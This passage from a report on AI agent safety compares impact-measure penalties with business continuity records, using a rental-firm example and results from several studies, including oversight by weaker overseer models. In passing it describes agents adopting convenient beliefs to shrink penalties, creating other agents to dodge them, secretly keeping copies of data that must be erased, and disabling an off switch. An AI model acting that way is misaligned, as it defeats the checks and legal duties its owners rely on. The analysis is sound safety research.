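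They also point out that an agent can calculate a penalty only from its own beliefs about the world. If the agent at PocketOS had calculated one from its guess about staging, the penalty would have been low. A strong incentive to keep the penalty low could even encourage an agent to adopt a convenient belief about the effects of its actions. Naiff and Goel found little research on this problem.

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent can do, which may differ from what the owner can do. Suppose an agent copies the scanned contracts to storage that only it can open, then deletes the originals. Relative reachability gives a penalty of zero because the agent can still restore the originals, but the firm can no longer open its contracts. Penalising gains in the agent's ability discourages some of this, but an agent can get around the penalty by setting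 up another agent that the penalty doesn't cover. Naiff and Goel note that a measure based directly on features of the world avoids this loophole, because it counts a change no matter who caused it. Such a measure could check whether the legal manager can still open the contracts.

### Choosing the weight

The agent causes damage if the penalty's weight is too low and does nothing if it is too high. The usual advice is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can skip over the safe range.

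Suppose the three files are two old logs and the scanned contracts. An agent earns 1 point for freeing some space by deleting one log, or 1.45 points for deleting that log and the contracts. From the table above, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.75:

| Weight β | Delete the log | Delete the log and the contracts | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.45 − 1.875 = −0.425 | Nothing |
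| 1.9 | 1 − 0.95 = +0.05 | 1.45 − 1.425 = +0.025 | Deletes the log |
| 1.25 | 1 − 0.625 = +0.375 | 1.45 − 0.9375 = +0.5125 | Deletes both |

Only weights between 1.8 and 2 give the right result. A designer who started at 10 and kept halving the weight would miss that range, because the agent does nothing at 2.5 and deletes the contracts at 1.25. Smaller steps would help, but the designer doesn't know in advance how small they have to be. In SafeLife, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

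Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask a person. The agent would then not have to weigh the contracts against a task reward. A badly chosen threshold would make it ask too often or too rarely, and asking too rarely could still let a dangerous action through.

### A test with language models

None of these experiments used a language model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. One model proposes or rates possible actions, and several weaker models, called overseers, score each action for a particular concern. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious baseline action. The system chooses the action with the highest rating after subtracting λ times the penalty.

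Instead of fixing λ in advance, the system adjusts it after each action:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − target)

Harm is 1 if the action caused a full violation and 0 if it caused none. The target is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after each violation and less cautious after each safe action.

Overman and Bayati tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

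| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0.0% | 35.0 |

The system kept violations fairly close to each target, and the loosest target cut them by about 40% with no loss of reward. The method also worked on a coding benchmark, where weaker models reviewed an agent that sometimes had instructions to insert security flaws.

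The system borrows the form of the earlier penalty but does not calculate lost options. Overseers judge each action, so whether a file is protected depends on whether they recognise that it matters. The method also has to observe harm to adjust. With a target of 5% and the η of 0.1 used in the games, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe actions cancel out one violation. After a long run without harm, the agent has more freedom than when it started. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is less suited to very rare catastrophes, and recommend separate checks on individual actions for those. At the rental firm, one violation could delete the scanned contracts, and raising λ afterwards would not restore them.

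## How continuity records and impact measures compare

A continuity record, such as an entry in the rental firm's register, states what people in the business think a resource is worth. An impact measure is a penalty calculated from the options an action removes. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests both approaches on the same decisions, so the verdicts in the table come from applying each definition by hand.

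### Five decisions at the rental firm

The reachability column uses the version of relative reachability that ignores recovery time. It assumes a world of three files, where permanently losing any one of them incurs a penalty of 0.5.

| Proposed action | Continuity record | Relative reachability | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a worthless old log that has no copy | Lowest tier: allow | 0.5: discourage | Delete it |
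| Take bookings offline for a day, then restore everything | Top tier, with a limit of eight hours: refuse | 0: allow | Refuse |
| Erase a customer's data because the law requires it | Protect, unless the record lists the legal duty | Discourage, unless the agent keeps a copy | Erase it, with all copies |
| Send the confidential customer list to an outsider | Allow, unless the record rates confidentiality | 0: allow | Refuse |
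| Delete the unlabelled folder | Unknown: wait or ask | 0.5: discourage | Wait for the legal manager |

The continuity record gives the right answer for both the log and the outage, while relative reachability gets both wrong. The penalty for the outage is zero only if the model of the world leaves out customers who booked elsewhere that day.

Both approaches have trouble with legally required erasure. The firm can fix its register by adding a field for legal duties. With relative reachability, a large enough task reward would make erasure worthwhile, but the agent would score higher by secretly keeping a copy, which would defeat the purpose of the law.

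If an agent sends out the customer list, every file stays in place and no service is interrupted. An agent that checks only the recovery time objective therefore gets no warning, and one that uses a reachability model gets a warning only if the model tracks who has read the list.

Both approaches protect the unlabelled folder, but relative reachability protects it no more than it protects the old log, so a reward large enough to make the agent delete the log would also make it delete the folder. The register marks the folder as "unknown", so the agent refers the question to a person.

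### Why the verdicts differ

Managers supply the values in a continuity record. Impact measures contain values too, although they are harder to see. Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are both cases of one formula:

deviation = Σₓ wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current state))

Here x is a source of value, such as a state the agent could reach or a goal it could pursue, and Vₓ is how well a situation serves it. The function f determines whether gains count as well as losses, and wₓ is the weight given to x. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so the log counts as much as the contracts. Designers can choose better weights and goals, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this brings back the original problem of specifying what people want.

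The approaches also treat time differently. Relative reachability can account for delays, but it treats a permanent loss as the longest possible delay, so in the three-file world, losing one file for a day always incurs a smaller penalty than losing another for good. A business impact analysis, by contrast, can rate a day without bookings as far worse than losing a log forever.

The reachability calculation also leaves out money. Krakovna and colleagues point out that their measure counts the steps needed to reach a state but not what those steps cost. If the firm could restore its bookings with one command that cost 50,000 dollars, the measure would count one step.

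Harm may also remain after the data is restored. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents' actions, includes in its definition of reversibility whether anyone can undo the real-world consequences, and scores reversibility separately from how many other systems depend on the resource. Waghmare and Sufi likewise do not treat reversibility as a substitute for severity, because an action can hurt people before it is remedied.

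Finally, a continuity record is easier to challenge than an impact penalty. It lists an owner, and an agent that finds weekend bookings in a supposedly disposable staging copy can show that owner the evidence. A penalty of 0.55 calculated from thirty random goals contains no particular fact to dispute. POLAR, which searches hand-written records for a way to undo each action, reports the step that caused a refusal. It also ignores disputed records and unapproved records drafted by a language model. A firm could likewise treat a disputed rating in its register as unknown until the owner settles it.

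### Do impact measures suit unfamiliar environments better?

Turner and colleagues report that their agents avoided side effects without anyone specifying what counted as one. That seems a clear advantage on a server with no register. But an impact measure still requires a way to represent what exists and to predict what will remain possible after an action.

An agent can often represent what exists easily, for example by listing the files on a disk in seconds, but predicting what remains possible is harder. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent began by assuming that it could not get from any state to any other, and revised this as it moved around. If an agent with the same starting assumption deletes one of three files as its first action, the only state it knows it has lost is the one it just left, so the penalty is 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125 instead of 0.5. With ten files, the penalty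 is 1 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.001. The penalty is the same whether or not the file has a backup, because the agent has never seen a restore.

An agent of this kind is therefore least cautious when it has the least experience. The gridworld agents overcame this with practice. Krakovna and colleagues' agents explored each world over 9,000 episodes, and Turner and colleagues' agents acted at random for 4,000 episodes. The rental firm could not let an agent practice this way on the only copy of its contracts.

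Language models offer a better starting point, since they can already predict what a delete command does. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models, trained on more than ten million recorded interactions, that predict what an agent will see after an action in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. *SafePred* (2026) uses such predictions to check a computer-using agent's actions before it takes them, and reports that this recognises long-term risks better than reacting to each action alone.

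*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts the effects of actions by simulating an environment from recordings of past sessions, without access to the original. Deleting a file may print nothing, yet a later attempt to read it must fail, so the simulator has to record the change when it happens. It can carry over knowledge from past sessions about how commands behave, but not about which files exist in the current one. If its record doesn't mention a file, it treats the file's existence as unknown. Long and colleagues tested whole sequences of actions only in two text games.

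Even an accurate simulator of the rental firm's storage would not show whether the insurer had kept copies of the contracts. The agent would need the same evidence to calculate the right penalty as it needs for the rebuild test. With an impact measure, the agent doesn't have to find out what each file is worth, but it protects worthless files too.

### Using the firm's activities as auxiliary goals

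The two approaches can be combined. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few goals relevant to the agent's surroundings would make it careful. They imagine an agent that first learns to handle vases, clean, and operate equipment, and is later penalised for anything that interferes with those goals. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) argues that an agent that will learn its true objective only later should stay able to complete a wide range of plausible ones. The activities rated in a firm's business impact analysis could serve as these goals, because they are a reasonable list of what the firm may want next.

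The formula here is a new construction for illustration, which nobody has tested:

penalty = Σᵢ wᵢ × max(Dᵢ(do nothing) − Dᵢ(act), 0)

Dᵢ is the number of days in the next year on which the firm's staff could carry out activity i, and wᵢ is the cost of interrupting it for a day. With invented costs, deleting the scanned contracts gives:

| Activity | Cost per day of interruption | Days possible if the agent does nothing | Days possible after the deletion | Penalty |
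|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking bookings | $72,000 | 365 | 365 | $0 |
| Settling damage disputes | $20 | 365 | 0 | $7,300 |
| Reporting sales | $50 | 365 | 365 | $0 |

If deleting the contracts saves 240 dollars a year in storage, the result is a net loss of 7,060 dollars. Moving them to a cheaper archive might save 180 dollars and interrupt disputes for one day, for a net gain of 160 dollars, so the agent archives them. The contracts are protected despite their low tier because the loss lasts all year. A one-day outage of bookings costs 72,000 dollars, and deleting the old log costs nothing. Because the saving and the penalty are both in dollars, the designer doesn't have to find a suitable λ by trial and error.

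The combination still requires prediction, as the impact measure does. Deleting the encryption key interrupts nothing today. Suppose the live database has a 2% chance of failing during the year, and the firm would need 30 extra days to resume bookings without readable backups. The expected loss is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 days, or 43,200 dollars. An agent whose forecast left out database failures would calculate a penalty of zero.

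An impact measure that takes its weights from the continuity record also inherits their gaps. If the firm's analysts considered only the five-day recovery time objective for the contracts, they might enter a cost of zero dollars a day, and the agent would delete the contracts.

The unlabelled folder is less protected than under either original approach. No rated activity uses it, so the penalty is zero and the agent deletes it to save 12 dollars. The firm would still need a separate rule that sends unlabelled resources to a person, and another for disclosures, because emailing the customer list to an outsider interrupts no activity.

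Unlike attainable utility preservation, this version measures what the staff can do, so an agent gains nothing by moving the contracts to storage that only it can open. It also ignores increases in what the staff can do, so the agent can repair a faulty backup without a penalty. But it no longer discourages an agent from collecting passwords or disabling its off switch.

### Published work that comes close

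The closest published method appears to be the one in *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021). The agent's reward includes the reward that others can expect to earn after it finishes, weighted separately for each party. In one version, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains none for leaving them better off. In another, the added reward depends on whichever party would end up worst off, which could stop a large benefit to the firm from outweighing the harm to one customer. The agent needs at least a rough idea of what each party values, which a register of activities could partly supply. The experiments used only small grids, where agents shared tools and a single factory key.

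Research on defending computer networks bases an agent's reward partly on how critical each machine is. In CAGE 2, a simulated network under attack, the defending agent loses 0.1 points per turn for a breached user machine, 1 for a breached server and 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server (*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, 2025). The agent also loses 1 point for restoring a machine, because this interrupts the machine's users. *Ask the Expert* (2026) similarly bases penalties for compromised machines on their importance to operations.

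Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, go further and score a defence by adding up disruption over time:

loss of resilience = Σ (weight of the goal × number of successful attacks on each server × cost to that goal)

The security goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the payroll example, stealing data affects the login and database servers but not the web server. The formula counts attacks and ignores what survives them, so hourly attacks that block bookings for a day would count 24 times, while one attack that destroys the contracts would count once. The permanent loss of the contracts would look minor unless somebody had set a very high cost for them.

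In alignment research, Overman and Bayati let any function that returns a number act as an overseer. A firm could therefore use its register as one of the overseers, though Overman and Bayati did not try this.

### Which comparisons researchers have tested

Researchers have compared impact measures with one another in gridworlds, and have compared methods based on written records with other safeguards. For example, Kang and colleagues tested POLAR against a language-model critic adapted from earlier work. Average reward was higher with POLAR than with the critic in all six airline combinations, but in only two of the other twelve.

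The most direct test of using criticality and reversibility together comes from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*. They simulated runs of 20 actions and compared ways to decide which actions need checking. CASEL multiplies an action's chance of failure by its consequence, then weighs the harm each check would prevent against the cost of the check. Reversibility determines which checks are available. The agent can try a reversible change in a sandbox, while a serious irreversible one can go to a person. All the methods in the table had the same computing budget:

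| How the system chooses what to check | Runs with a high-consequence failure | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| By chance of failure | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| By consequence | 4.38% | 13.8% |
| By chance × consequence | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL without sandboxes or human approval | 15.53% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of CASEL's benefit to matching the check to the action's reversibility. But the version in the last row also lacks CASEL's two strongest checks, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the matching and how much from those checks.

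The simulation also assumes that human approval leaves only 4% of failures in place, whereas an automated check leaves 42%. But Anthropic's paid testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands. If approvals worked that badly, the automated check would be the better choice, and ranking by consequence, which relies most on people, would lose much of its lead.

The simulation also includes few or no cases where continuity records and impact measures disagree. Most irreversible actions had consequence scores between 0.55 and 1, where 1 is the worst, and most reversible ones scored between 0.15 and 0.70. Such a simulation would rarely or never include an irreversible deletion of a worthless log, or a reversible outage that does more harm than any permanent loss.
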